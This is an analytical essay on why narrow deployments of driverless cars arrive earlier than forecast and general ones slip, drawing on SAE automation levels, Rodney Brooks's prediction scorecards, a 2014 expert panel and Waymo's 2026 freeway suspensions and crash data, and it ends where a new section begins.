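# Why narrow AI deployment comes early and general deployment slips, and how to forecast both

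## Narrow and general deployment, and what a forecast of each claims

A narrow deployment is real use of an automated system without constant human control, but only in chosen places, for chosen tasks or under chosen conditions. A robot arm that welds the same seam all day is an example. A general deployment is real use wherever, and for whatever, people would use a competent person, with no list of permitted conditions. A household robot that could take on any chore in any home would qualify. Forecasters seem to expect narrow deployment too late and general deployment too early. People still doubt narrow systems when they arrive, and they keep predicting for a very long time that general ones are a few years away.

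Cars show the contrast. On October 14, 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). A person in Tampa can use an app to hail a car with nobody at the wheel and ride it within the service area, but cannot take it to Atlanta.

Now suppose that this person wants to own a car that drives itself anywhere a human driver would go, whether to Atlanta or up a mountain in the rain. No one sells such a car. The nearest thing is Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel that Tesla has begun to offer to selected buyers for $29,990 plus $299 a month. According to Muller's *Tesla's Cybercab* (2026), the sales agreements confine the car, even on road trips, to areas that Tesla approves and may redraw after the sale. Whether a deployment is narrow depends on whether someone keeps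 a list of where the car may go, so the Cybercab is a narrow deployment too, even with a private owner.

### Operating domain and fallback

That list is part of the system's operating domain, meaning the stated conditions (such as place, weather, speed and type of task) in which it may work. Engineers who build driving systems call this the operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes as when and where a feature is meant to function. The fullest account is in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard the engineering society wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. One of its examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles an hour. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a sea port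 to a distribution center 30 miles away, along specified roads.

Some domains are so simple that they were automated long ago. Airport shuttles have driven themselves for decades, as SAE International points out, because they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everything else out.

SAE International notes that a manufacturer may limit the domain for business reasons, such as expected revenue or risk management. If Waymo leaves out a city, a forecaster cannot tell from a map of the domain whether the cars would drive badly there or the company expects to lose money there.

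Domains can shrink as well. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on November 11, 2026, to keep its driverless cars off freeways after several had driven into active construction zones. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

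Fallback is what happens when the system cannot cope. A driverless car may pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and summon help. SAE International calls the resulting safe stop a minimal risk condition. The operator may also keep people on call. In one of SAE International's examples, a car halts in front of an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote person looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car still does all the driving. If the remote person took over the steering and braking, SAE International would class this as remote driving, not automation.

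Fallback partly explains how narrow deployments can start early. A driverless taxi that occasionally stops and waits for advice will annoy its passenger and perhaps the drivers behind it, but a company can tolerate that if the software detects its own trouble and the car has somewhere safe to stop. The car usually has such a place on a quiet street but may not on a freeway at full speed. The company can exclude freeways from a narrow deployment, but not from a general one.

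### The levels of driving automation

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, according to how the system and the person divide the work:

- **Level 0.** The person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or a moment of emergency braking from the car.
- **Level 1.** The system either steers or controls speed, and the person does the rest.
- **Level 2.** The system steers and controls speed, while the person watches the road and supervises.
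- **Level 3.** The system does all the driving inside its operating domain, but a person must be ready to take over when it sends an alert.
- **Level 4.** The system does all the driving inside its operating domain and handles its own fallback, so no one need be ready to take over.
- **Level 5.** The system does the same with no limit of domain.

A level 4 car therefore has full control within a stated domain, and a level 5 car has it everywhere. The step from level 3 to level 4 makes the car, rather than the driver, responsible for dealing with trouble. Level 5 changes only where and when the car may drive, but the car must then handle every snowy village and badly marked farm road in the region.

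Even level 5 allows some limits. The car only has to handle conditions that a driver of typical skill could reasonably manage, so it need not drive in a blizzard that would stop a person too. SAE International would also count a car as level 5 if it could drive on every road in the United States but could not cross into Canada or Mexico, as long as the reason was legal or commercial and not a lack of ability.

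The SAE levels of driving automation make poor forecast targets on their own. An airport shuttle and a taxi that drives in city traffic are both level 4, so "level 4 by 2030" has already come true. A useful forecast also has to name a domain. Outsiders can't determine a feature's level by testing it. Manufacturers assign the levels themselves, based on what they designed a feature to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. SAE also says that the levels imply no order of deployment, so a company can reach level 4 without passing through level 3. Levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars, so the same vehicle might have a level 2 feature for highways and a level 4 feature that parks it.

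General deployment is easier to check, because it depends on whether people can send the car wherever a competent driver would go.

### Possible, in first use, prevalent

Someone who asks when cars will drive themselves may mean any of three events. A task is possible once someone has shown a system doing it. A product reaches first use when it first serves real users, and prevalence when it becomes the usual way of doing the job.

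In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks blames many bad predictions on people who jump between stages like these, using driverless cars as an example. In 1987 he attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. In 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars, out onto Highway 101 and back. Waymo is now licensed for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which Brooks calls tiny compared with the number of cars in the city. In November 2026 it stopped driving on freeways, the kind of road used in the Munich demonstration, at least for a time. A demonstration shows that a system can do a task on some occasion, but it took decades longer for driverless cars to carry strangers every day without supervision.

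First use often has more than one possible date, and in Tampa it has at least two. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported on September 2 that Waymo was gradually letting in users there after tens of thousands had signed up across Tampa, Denver and San Diego. Six weeks later, anyone in the city could use the service. A forecaster could reasonably choose either date but must do so before the event.

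Driverless taxis are far from prevalent even where they do well. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state data to put Waymo's driverless rides in California at about 357,000 a week in September 2026. That is a substantial business, but it amounts to less than one ride a week for every hundred Californians.

The Cybercab may soon be another case of first use without prevalence. Hogan reported in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* that a Tesla vice president hoped to deliver the first cars to private customers before the end of 2026, while chief executive Elon Musk said Tesla would keep the great majority for its own taxi fleet. If Tesla delivers on time, a forecast of the first private delivery will come true, while a forecast that private ownership will become common will remain open.

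Brooks expects even software, which costs nothing to copy, to take 20 years or more to go from first use to prevalence, and hardware to take longer. His evidence on software is mainly the operating system Unix, which Bell Labs began in 1969, and its free descendant Linux, which Microsoft adopted only in 2012. One family of operating systems is weak evidence for a general rule. When a reader suggested that adoption cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people had made the same mistake in all of his examples. Perhaps they had, but that describes how people think, whereas the speed of adoption can be measured for each technology.

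Each of the three events can happen in a narrow domain or without domain limits. The question about cars is therefore six questions, and their answers may be decades apart.

### The vocabulary of forecasts

A group's median forecast is the middle answer when the forecasts are put in date order. If five experts in 2020 were asked when driverless taxis would first serve the public in a certain city, and they answered 2024, 2026, 2030, 2040 and never, the median would be 2030. "Never" counts as the latest answer, but it would make an average impossible to calculate. A forecast range shows the spread, and here the middle three answers run from 2026 to 2040. A single person can also give a median and a range. That median is the date by which the person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

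If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of all events will happen before their median dates, so a taxi service that opens in the invented city in 2027, ahead of its median, is not evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. Ten services in ten different fields all opening ahead of their medians would be evidence, because that would happen only about once in a thousand tries if the medians were sound and the ten were independent.

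Some forecasts give only a bound. A "no earlier than" forecast gives a date before which the event will not happen but doesn't say when it will. The 2014 expert panel behind Underwood's *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems* made one when it put an automated taxi at least 15 years off. A company that promises a product "by" some year gives the opposite bound. When the forecasts are scored, "no earlier than 2029" is wrong only if the event happens before then, while "by 2020" is wrong only if the event happens later or not at all.

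Someone beats a forecast by bringing the event about before the forecast date. A forecast slips when its date moves later as time passes, so that the event gets no nearer. Suppose, again with invented dates, that a company says in 2016 that its car will drive itself anywhere by 2021, and says in 2021 that the car will do so by 2026. The forecast has slipped, because the event is still five years away. If the company had said 2023 in its second statement, it would have admitted a delay, but the wait would have shrunk from five years to two. A forecaster needs the earlier dates as well as the latest one to tell these cases apart.

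Comparing forecasts that were beaten with forecasts that slipped can mislead, because a forecast can be beaten only if the event happens, but it can slip as soon as a forecaster revises the date. General deployment of driverless cars has not happened, so no forecast of it can have been beaten yet. At any given moment, the successes on record are things that have already arrived, and these are mostly narrow.

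### The claim and its candidate explanations

The claim to test is that narrow deployments tend to arrive earlier than forecasters expected, and general deployments later. People often confuse this with the weaker claim that narrow deployment comes before general deployment. The weaker claim is nearly true by definition, since a car that can drive everywhere can drive in Tampa, and it would hold even if every forecast were perfect. Testing the stronger claim, which is about forecast errors, means comparing each deployment with forecasts of that same deployment, and first use with forecasts of first use.

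There are several possible explanations for why general deployment lags narrow deployment, and more than one may be right. The obstacle may be the long tail, the many situations in open-ended work that are each too uncommon to prepare for. The operator of a narrow system can choose a domain that leaves most of them out. The consequences of failure may matter more, since a system that is nearly always right suits jobs in which mistakes do little harm or someone catches them, and general use includes jobs where neither is true. Expansion may also be slow because even a system that works well has to take on new territory piece by piece. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported one such step, which Waymo spread over five areas and completed within a week.

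The remaining explanation is that people record and remember forecasts selectively. They remember skeptics saying that narrow uses were years away and companies saying that general ones would arrive by next year. Whatever the technology can do, the skeptics' forecasts can only be wrong by giving too late a date, and the companies' only by giving too early a one.

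## Deciding what counts as deployed

After choosing between first use and prevalence, a forecaster still has to specify where the system works, who is watching it or on call, how many users or places it must reach, and who may buy it. Each of these choices can move the date by years. People who argue about whether driverless taxis have arrived often agree on the facts but have made these choices differently.

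Tesla's Cybercab shows why it matters whether a person is supervising the system. In early September 2026 Tesla launched it as a driverless taxi in six cities in Texas and Florida, according to Khalifeh (2026), in *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City*. At about the same time, New Yorkers saw Cybercabs in Manhattan and Brooklyn with a steering wheel and a person behind it. The city transportation department's view was that Tesla was testing a supervised system and so needed no permit, according to Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* Whether a forecast that Cybercabs would reach New York by 2027 has come true depends on whether supervised cars count.

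The number and choice of users can change a deployment date just as much. In 2019 Waymo ran driverless taxis in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, did not count them. Chandler was the 84th largest city in the country, and the service had started with a few hundred approved riders and grown to 1,500 a month. A remote safety driver oversaw every ride, and the taxis did not run in the rain. A forecaster who counts any passenger in any town would date driverless taxis to 2019, but requiring a big city and a service open to everyone makes the date several years later.

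Whether a system counts as deployed can also depend on who may buy it and at what price. On Manifold, a website where people trade on questions with play money, one market was titled *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?* A trader asked whether it would resolve Yes as soon as a European city approved Waymo for level 5. The market's creator replied that it was about private ownership, and only then added this to the description. On price, Brooks allowed five years between an expensive home robot and an affordable one.

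### Brooks's taxi forecasts

Place has perhaps the largest effect, as the taxi forecasts Brooks published on January 1, 2018, show. He forecast "viable sustainable businesses" rather than demonstrations, using "no earlier than" and "by" dates as well as "not in my lifetime", which meant not before 2050. He expected companies to start in certain parts of certain cities, perhaps only at certain hours and in good weather, and he gave later dates for services with fewer of those limits.

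All the taxi rows have no-earlier-than dates. The last two columns below score them as of December 2026, the first counting services whose staff advise the cars remotely and the second excluding those services.

| Event | No earlier than | Score counting remote help | Score excluding remote help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxis in a major US city, with marked stops and limits on weather and hours | 2022 | Right | Right |
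| Such services over wider areas in 10 major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Right | Right |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Almost certainly right | Almost certainly right |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere in a restricted area of a major US city | 2032 | Wrong, by about eight years | Open |
| Service on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open | Open |

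(Brooks's later copies of the table have 2021 in the first row, which does not change the result.)

Brooks reviews the table every January and colors each date that he can settle. Green means he was right, red that he was too pessimistic and blue that he was too optimistic. He colors a no-earlier-than date green once the year arrives without the event, but he may later change it to pale blue if the event still has not happened. He did this in 2022 with his prediction about a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), he doubted that he deserved credit for such rows, since nobody had been working on the idea.

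The 2032 row is the disputed one. Brooks (2025), in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, conceded that Waymo now had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had described, eight years early. He added a category called "hemming and hawing" instead of calling this a miss. It covers cases where something seems to have arrived before his date but differs underneath from what companies had promised. They had promised cars that drove themselves, and Waymo's cars had people helping them. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counted three crews: agents who take passengers' calls, staff who send the cars commands, and gig workers who go out and shut doors. He cares about this because a taxi without a driver was supposed to be much cheaper to run, and the crews reduce the saving.

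In a Hacker News discussion headed *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a commenter called coderintherye accused Brooks of changing his criteria after Waymo had proved his prediction wrong. Another, sashank_1509, expected him to keep doing so. Even if Waymo needed help only once in 1,000 miles, this commenter said, Brooks could multiply that rate by all the miles Americans drive, get more than three billion interventions a year, and say that the cars did not drive themselves. Others defended Brooks, arguing that a car with human operators is not self-driving in any sensible meaning of the word.

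The dates of Brooks's notes partly clear him. His 2018 table doesn't mention remote staff, but in a note dated January 1, 2019, reprinted in his 2020 scorecard, he explained that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". By January 2022 he was describing the 2018 meaning more broadly, as having no one in the loop at a company office. So he had published a strict definition three years before he needed it. But the 2019 wording would not have ruled out Waymo's cars, because Waymo's staff advise the cars and, by Brooks's account, do not work the steering, brakes or accelerator.

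The SAE standard does not count remote advice as driving, so a car that receives it can still be level 4. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, held, contrary to the standard, that a car with remote helpers falls somewhat short of level 4. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, thought that Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, was offering driver assistance with the assistant outside the car. The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* defended Waymo, quoting the company's statement that its software "independently remains in control of driving".

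Two other conditions might keep the row open. The stops have to be arbitrary, but Waymo chooses where to stop. On one recent ride, Brooks spent more than 20 minutes on the phone with customer support, and the car still left him somewhere other than his house. The service also has to be a viable business, but public figures show only Waymo's revenue, not whether it makes a profit.

Even so, the row looks like a miss. Brooks wrote beside it in 2018 that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this. That comment describes what the passenger gets, and by the end of 2024 passengers in San Francisco were getting most of it. Someone forecasting a taxi company's wage bill can still fairly treat the row as open.

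Whether Waymo's service counts as deployed makes a large difference to Brooks's score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Brooks gave no probabilities, so this example assumes that "no earlier than" meant a 5% chance of the event coming sooner. If Waymo's service counts, the 2032 row scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025. If nothing counts before 2032, it scores (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025. Assuming the other four rows hold, the average over all five is about 0.18 with the miss and 0.0025 without it. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is worse than either average.

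Brooks relaxed his own rule for the 50-city forecast. He allowed remote helpers, though not a safety driver in a front seat, which made the milestone easier to reach and so his forecast more likely to fail. He still called it in his favor in mid-2026, because Waymo would have had to double its cities that year and then reach five times as many in 2027. Tesla's launch came after that call, but its six cities and Waymo's 13 operating areas total at most 19.

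The Greenwich Village row may stay open for reasons that have little to do with driving. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions were keeping Waymo out of New York while it operated in 10 other American cities. If that lasts until 2035, Brooks will be right about the date, but nobody will have learned whether the cars could handle the streets. He also makes an exception if the authorities ban parking and human drivers there first.

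Another Hacker News complaint was that no-earlier-than dates are too safe, since a forecast that flying cars will be common no earlier than 2025 stays true if they arrive in 2060. That is a fair criticism of such dates as estimates, because a lower bound doesn't give a forecaster a median. But Brooks was mainly answering executives who in 2017 were promising fully autonomous cars within a few years, and a lower bound is enough to contradict them.

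### Questions for other people to settle

Brooks judges his own forecasts. A critic on Hacker News wanted him to use a public forecasting platform instead, but loose wording can cause trouble for an outside judge too. The Manifold market *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi* excluded services with a "test, backup or remote human driver". One trader was sure that Waymo counted despite its remote helpers, but another pointed to the word "remote". A trader betting on Yes sold their position because the criteria were ambiguous, and a trader betting on No also sold.

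Jeff Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* defines its terms more carefully. Atwood, a programmer, has bet fellow programmer John Carmack $10,000 for charity that level 5 cars will not be commercially available for passenger use in major cities by January 1, 2030. "Major" means the ten most populous cities in the United States, and the cars must drive in all conditions short of disasters and emergencies. The journey must also need "zero human attention", but that could mean only the passenger's attention or also that of someone in a control room. The level 5 requirement is a problem too, because a company could label its own cars level 5 and say it keeps them in a few cities for commercial reasons.

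*Will an ordinary person be able to take a self-driving taxi* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, did not use levels. It was about whether an ordinary person could ride from Oakland to San Francisco during rush hour on January 1, 2024. "Ordinary" rules out employees and chosen testers, and the route crosses San Francisco Bay in heavy traffic. The community forecast, from 107 forecasters, was 1%, and Metaculus resolved the question No in March 2024. It is much easier to settle than Atwood's, although one could object that New Year's Day has no rush hour.

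A question about level 4 driving can resolve before one about level 3, because a taxi company can run level 4 cars in one city while carmakers are still deciding whether to sell a level 3 feature to the public. Anyone comparing the resolution dates of two questions has to check which level and which kind of customer each question covers.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many autonomous vehicle collisions will the California DMV record* (2023) is the best model for settling a question cleanly. It covered the last three months of 2023 and relied on the state's own collision records. Forecasting closed on December 31, but the organizers waited until late January to resolve the question so that late reports could come in.

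### Brooks's four time scales

A forecaster also has to know what kind of change a question is about. Brooks distinguishes four. Research usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from an idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. The first mathematical model of a neuron dates from 1943, but neural networks overtook other methods of labeling images only in 2012. Hype can build within months. By his account, San Francisco's buses carried no advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025, and not long afterwards almost all the AI advertisements on them were for agents. Those advertisements are evidence of hype, not deployment. Deployment at scale takes 20 years or more, even for software. Reshaping the economy, as domestic electricity and shipping containers did, takes more than 50 years of use at scale.

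The main objection is that software now spreads faster than this. Brooks's best evidence against it is IPv6, a new internet addressing system that engineers defined in 1996 because the old one was going to run out of addresses. Brooks pointed out in 2018 that 99% of traffic still used the old system in 2014. By the end of 2017, IPv6 carried from under 2% to just over 20% of traffic, depending on the type. Brooks would have expected it to be universal by about 2010, based on his usual rules of thumb.

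However, IPv6 may be an unusually slow case, because network operators gained little by switching before others did and found workarounds. When a reader of the 2018 post raised the rapid spread of mobile phones, Brooks answered that phones could grow up alongside what people already had, whereas driverless cars need a share of limited street space, so somebody has to lose something. That argument suggests that software can spread quickly, because a program that runs on machines people already own, beside their old way of working, takes nothing away from anyone. Brooks also did not foresee how fast the use of some hardware would grow. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his forecasts and 582 times eight years later. His 20 years looks like a reasonable starting point for systems that require equipment or whole organizations to change, but too long for software that people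 can start using right away.

### A question that two people would settle alike

The following template fixes the four things, along with the date and the evidence:

> Before [date], will [any company, or a named one] offer [the service] to [anyone who signs up, approved users or private buyers] in [named place], during [hours] and in [weather], with [people allowed or not allowed in the vehicle, following it or advising remotely], for at least [number of days or trips], according to [public record]? Forecasting closes on [date], and the question resolves on [later date]. If the record is missing, the question resolves according to [second source].

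Here is an example question with invented thresholds. Before January 1, 2030, will any company sell driverless taxi rides to anyone with its app between any two addresses in Greenwich Village, at all hours and in any weather when ordinary taxis are running, for 90 days in a row? No employee may be in the car or following it. Remote staff may advise the car but may not steer or brake. The question resolves two months after it closes, based on the city transportation department's permits and the company's published service map, or on two newspaper reports if either is missing.

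The most common sign of a badly worded question is a vague term. "Major", "generally available" and "fully" all need a number or a list, as Atwood's bet has for cities. Another sign is a condition that depends on a company's private data. Brooks reported in early 2025 that Waymo's cars received remote help every one to two miles, while a Hacker News commenter had heard that it was more than 100. Without figures from Waymo, nobody could settle a question that depended on the rate. A third sign is a pile of clarifications in the comments. The creator of the Manifold question on level 5 had to explain there that a human could buy the ferry ticket but that the car must understand staff waving it into a lane.

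A draft definition is worth testing on past cases before anyone forecasts with it. Two people who disagree about driverless cars can each use it to judge Chandler in 2019, San Francisco at the end of 2024 and the Cybercabs in New York in September 2026. If they reach different answers, the wording needs more work.

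## The forecast record for self-driving cars

In 2014 Steven Underwood, a researcher at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, asked 20 experts in robotics, cars and transportation when six kinds of automated vehicle would reach the American market. He described each kind separately and recorded the median and spread of the answers. Enough years have passed to check most of the forecasts.

Underwood used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers a questionnaire several times and sees everyone's anonymous answers between rounds. His panel completed three rounds in about a year. He then put the same questions to 217 people at a symposium on automated vehicles in San Francisco and to 157 people, mostly engineers, at a conference in Detroit. He showed both groups the panel's medians first, so neither was an independent check. The symposium group's median was the same as the panel's for three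 systems and one or two years later for the other three.

In the table, the brackets hold the middle half of the answers, from the first quartile to the third.

| System | Panel | Symposium | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed shuttle in a pedestrian zone (level 4) | 2016 (2015–2017) | 2018 (2016–2020) | Trials from about 2017, usually with an attendant aboard; never common |
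| Freeway driving, with a person ready to take over (level 3) | 2018 (2017–2019) | 2019 (2018–2020) | Mercedes sold a version for slow traffic on some freeways from about the end of 2023 |
| Freeway driving, with the car handling its own fallback (level 4) | 2019 (2018–2022) | 2020 (2018–2024) | Waymo's taxis from November 2025, halted twice in 2026 |
| Trucks driving in close formation, with a driver in each (level 4) | 2020 (2019–2022) | 2020 (2019–2024) | Leading developers gave up between 2019 and 2021 |
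| Freeways and city streets, with a person in the driver's seat who need not watch (level 4) | 2025 (2024–2028) | 2025 (2024–2030) | Taxis drive this way inside their service areas; open for private cars |
| Whole trips anywhere with no human help (level 5) | 2030 (2025–2035) | 2030 (2027–2035) | Open |

(Underwood's text is inconsistent about a few quartiles. The panel's third quartile for city streets, for instance, appears as both 2028 and 2030.)

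The panel agreed most closely about the shuttle and the level 3 freeway car, with half of the answers for each falling within two years of each other. The shuttle arrived on time only if trials with an attendant count. The freeway car arrived about five years late and was much more limited than the entrance-to-exit system Underwood had described. Of the four systems whose first use forecasters can now date or write off, at most one arrived within the middle half of the panel's answers, while well-calibrated ranges would have included about two. Four related systems are a small sample, but the misses were large.

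The Delphi method may have made the panel overconfident. Across all the systems, panelists answered "never" nine times in the first round and only once in the last. Underwood read this as growing confidence that the systems were feasible, and in University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The road ahead* (2014) he said the near absence of "never" had surprised him. But a Delphi panel can also converge because people drop an unusual view when they see that nobody shares it. For truck platoons, "never" would have been the best answer so far.

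Forecasts of how common self-driving cars would become were less accurate than forecasts of when they would first be used. Underwood used the panel's dates to build a scenario in which close to 35% of the cars sold in 2025 could drive themselves on freeways, but the actual share was close to zero.

### The taxi that came first

The panel expected driverless taxis to come last, but they were the first of these vehicles to become a lasting business. Waymo has run a robotaxi service in a few cities since 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

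Underwood had used the taxi to illustrate level 5. He asked the panel about a vehicle that controls the whole trip on highways and surface streets, in town and country, without a human. No such vehicle exists, so the 2030 median is still unresolved and may prove too early. He did not ask about a driverless taxi confined to part of a city. The nearest question, about level 4 driving on city streets, allowed geographic limits but included a person in the driver's seat.

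The panel never forecast Waymo's service, so strictly speaking it didn't put the date too late. But Underwood's preface dropped the panel's conditions and put "something like an automated taxi" at least 15 years away. A reader who took that to mean 2029 at the earliest was wrong by about nine years. The panel also gave 2030 as its median date for the first state law letting people ride in a fully self-driving car without sitting in the driver's seat, but passengers near Phoenix were doing that a decade earlier.

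Google's two-seat prototype, which had no steering wheel and a top speed of about 25 miles an hour, was public in 2014. Underwood included a picture of it in his report and classified it under shuttles for pedestrian zones. Google's project later became Waymo.

### Narrow systems that failed

Underwood explained that shuttles and freeway cars should come early because both would operate where access was limited. Shuttles would keep to zones closed to ordinary cars, and freeways have one-way traffic, no intersections and no pedestrians. This is the usual argument for expecting narrow deployments first, but here it led to wrong predictions about which self-driving vehicles would arrive early.

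Shuttles did reach the public. The University of Michigan ran two, made by the French company Navya, on its Ann Arbor campus from June 2018 to December 2019, with a safety conductor on each. Navya went into receivership in 2023. Underwood had expected a top speed of 15 to 25 miles an hour and allowed for an operator on board to help passengers. A shuttle like that competes with walking over short distances and with an ordinary bus over longer ones, and it saves no wages while it carries an attendant.

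Truck platoons had a similar weakness. The trucks would follow each other closely to cut wind resistance and save fuel, but Underwood told the panel to assume a driver in every cab, so saving fuel was nearly the only benefit. In January 2019 the truck maker Daimler gave up on platooning after its tests showed smaller savings than it had expected, even in perfect conditions. Peloton, the best-known American platooning developer, closed in 2021.

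Both had a narrower task than a city taxi and were arguably easier to build, but they failed mainly because few customers wanted what they offered at the price. A forecaster who ranks systems by technical difficulty alone will predict some narrow deployments too early. The ranking should also account for who would pay and how much of the existing cost the system removes.

### Freeways

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of running its cars on freeways autonomously without passengers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). That was about six years after the panel's median forecast for a freeway car that doesn't need a human as a fallback, and about five years after Waymo opened its taxis to the public on ordinary streets.

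The freeway service then ran for about six months before Waymo suspended it. In May 2026, several of its cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction. Barmann (2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*) quoted a passenger whose car had gone through the cones, swerved around trucks and left the police behind. Waymo recalled its software and updated it to handle construction and emergency closures better. The cars were starting to return to freeways by July 29, according to Holt (2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

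Despite the repair, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5. Another tried to drive around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. These incidents led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and led to Waymo's second nationwide pause of the year. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incursions had continued even after the earlier corrections, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Before they can return to freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind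 the wheel.

A construction zone removes the features that made freeways look easy to the panel, because it puts people on foot beside fast traffic and moves the lanes. Underwood also noted that the panelists had not discussed in any detail how a freeway car would fail safely. He supposed that it would stop on the shoulder or drive to an exit, which may not be possible where construction has closed the shoulder.

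Waymo told reporters that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and a regulator with a higher tolerance for risk might have let the cars continue. The bar may therefore reflect a choice by the state as well as a limit of the technology. But the same error had come back after Waymo attempted a repair, which suggests the trouble is partly technical. Driverless freeway taxis were first used in November 2025, but forecasters do not have a date for dependable use.

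### Waymo's crash figures

The main argument for Waymo's cars is that they rarely crash. Through June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

The calculation compares two rates. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for the human benchmark, and

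1 − 0.67 / 3.77 ≈ 0.82.

Over 271.3 million miles, the human rate gives about 1,023 injury crashes and Waymo's about 182, a difference of 841.

Waymo's own crashes come from reports that federal rules require it to file, and it counts them whoever was at fault. The human rate comes from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities. Waymo adjusts that rate in three ways:

- It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, and leaves out freeways.
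- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others.
- It raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that, by a federal estimate, people never report to the police.

The adjustment for unreported crashes is the easiest to challenge, because Waymo applies a national estimate to particular cities and acknowledges that reporting may differ from place to place. If Waymo made the adjustment by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the human rate without it would be about 2.56, and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, but the 95% reduction there is based on about three serious crashes by Waymo's cars against an expected 58, so a few more would change it noticeably.

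The reductions also vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only about half fewer than the 169 expected, and these made up nearly half of all their injury crashes.

Researchers outside the company found a smaller advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). It counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt. To identify these among Waymo's crashes, researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable driver would have called the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis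 crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles.

The results differ more by city. The institute found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, though the Austin sample was small, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they count different crashes and cover different distances, but the size of Waymo's advantage in any one city is hard to determine when it depends this much on the method. Both analyses still show a large overall advantage for Waymo.

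Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so data from past miles may not reflect how its current cars perform. He also thought driverless cars would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Underwood's expert panel set a lower standard in 2014, when three-quarters of its members wanted automated vehicles to be at least twice as safe as a human driver. Waymo has passed that standard on city streets by either analysis.

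Waymo's safety data did not settle the question of freeways. Its human benchmark excludes them, and crash counts don't record when a car drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone. So in 2026 Waymo could publish its best safety record so far and lose part of its operating domain in the same few months.

### What the companies promised

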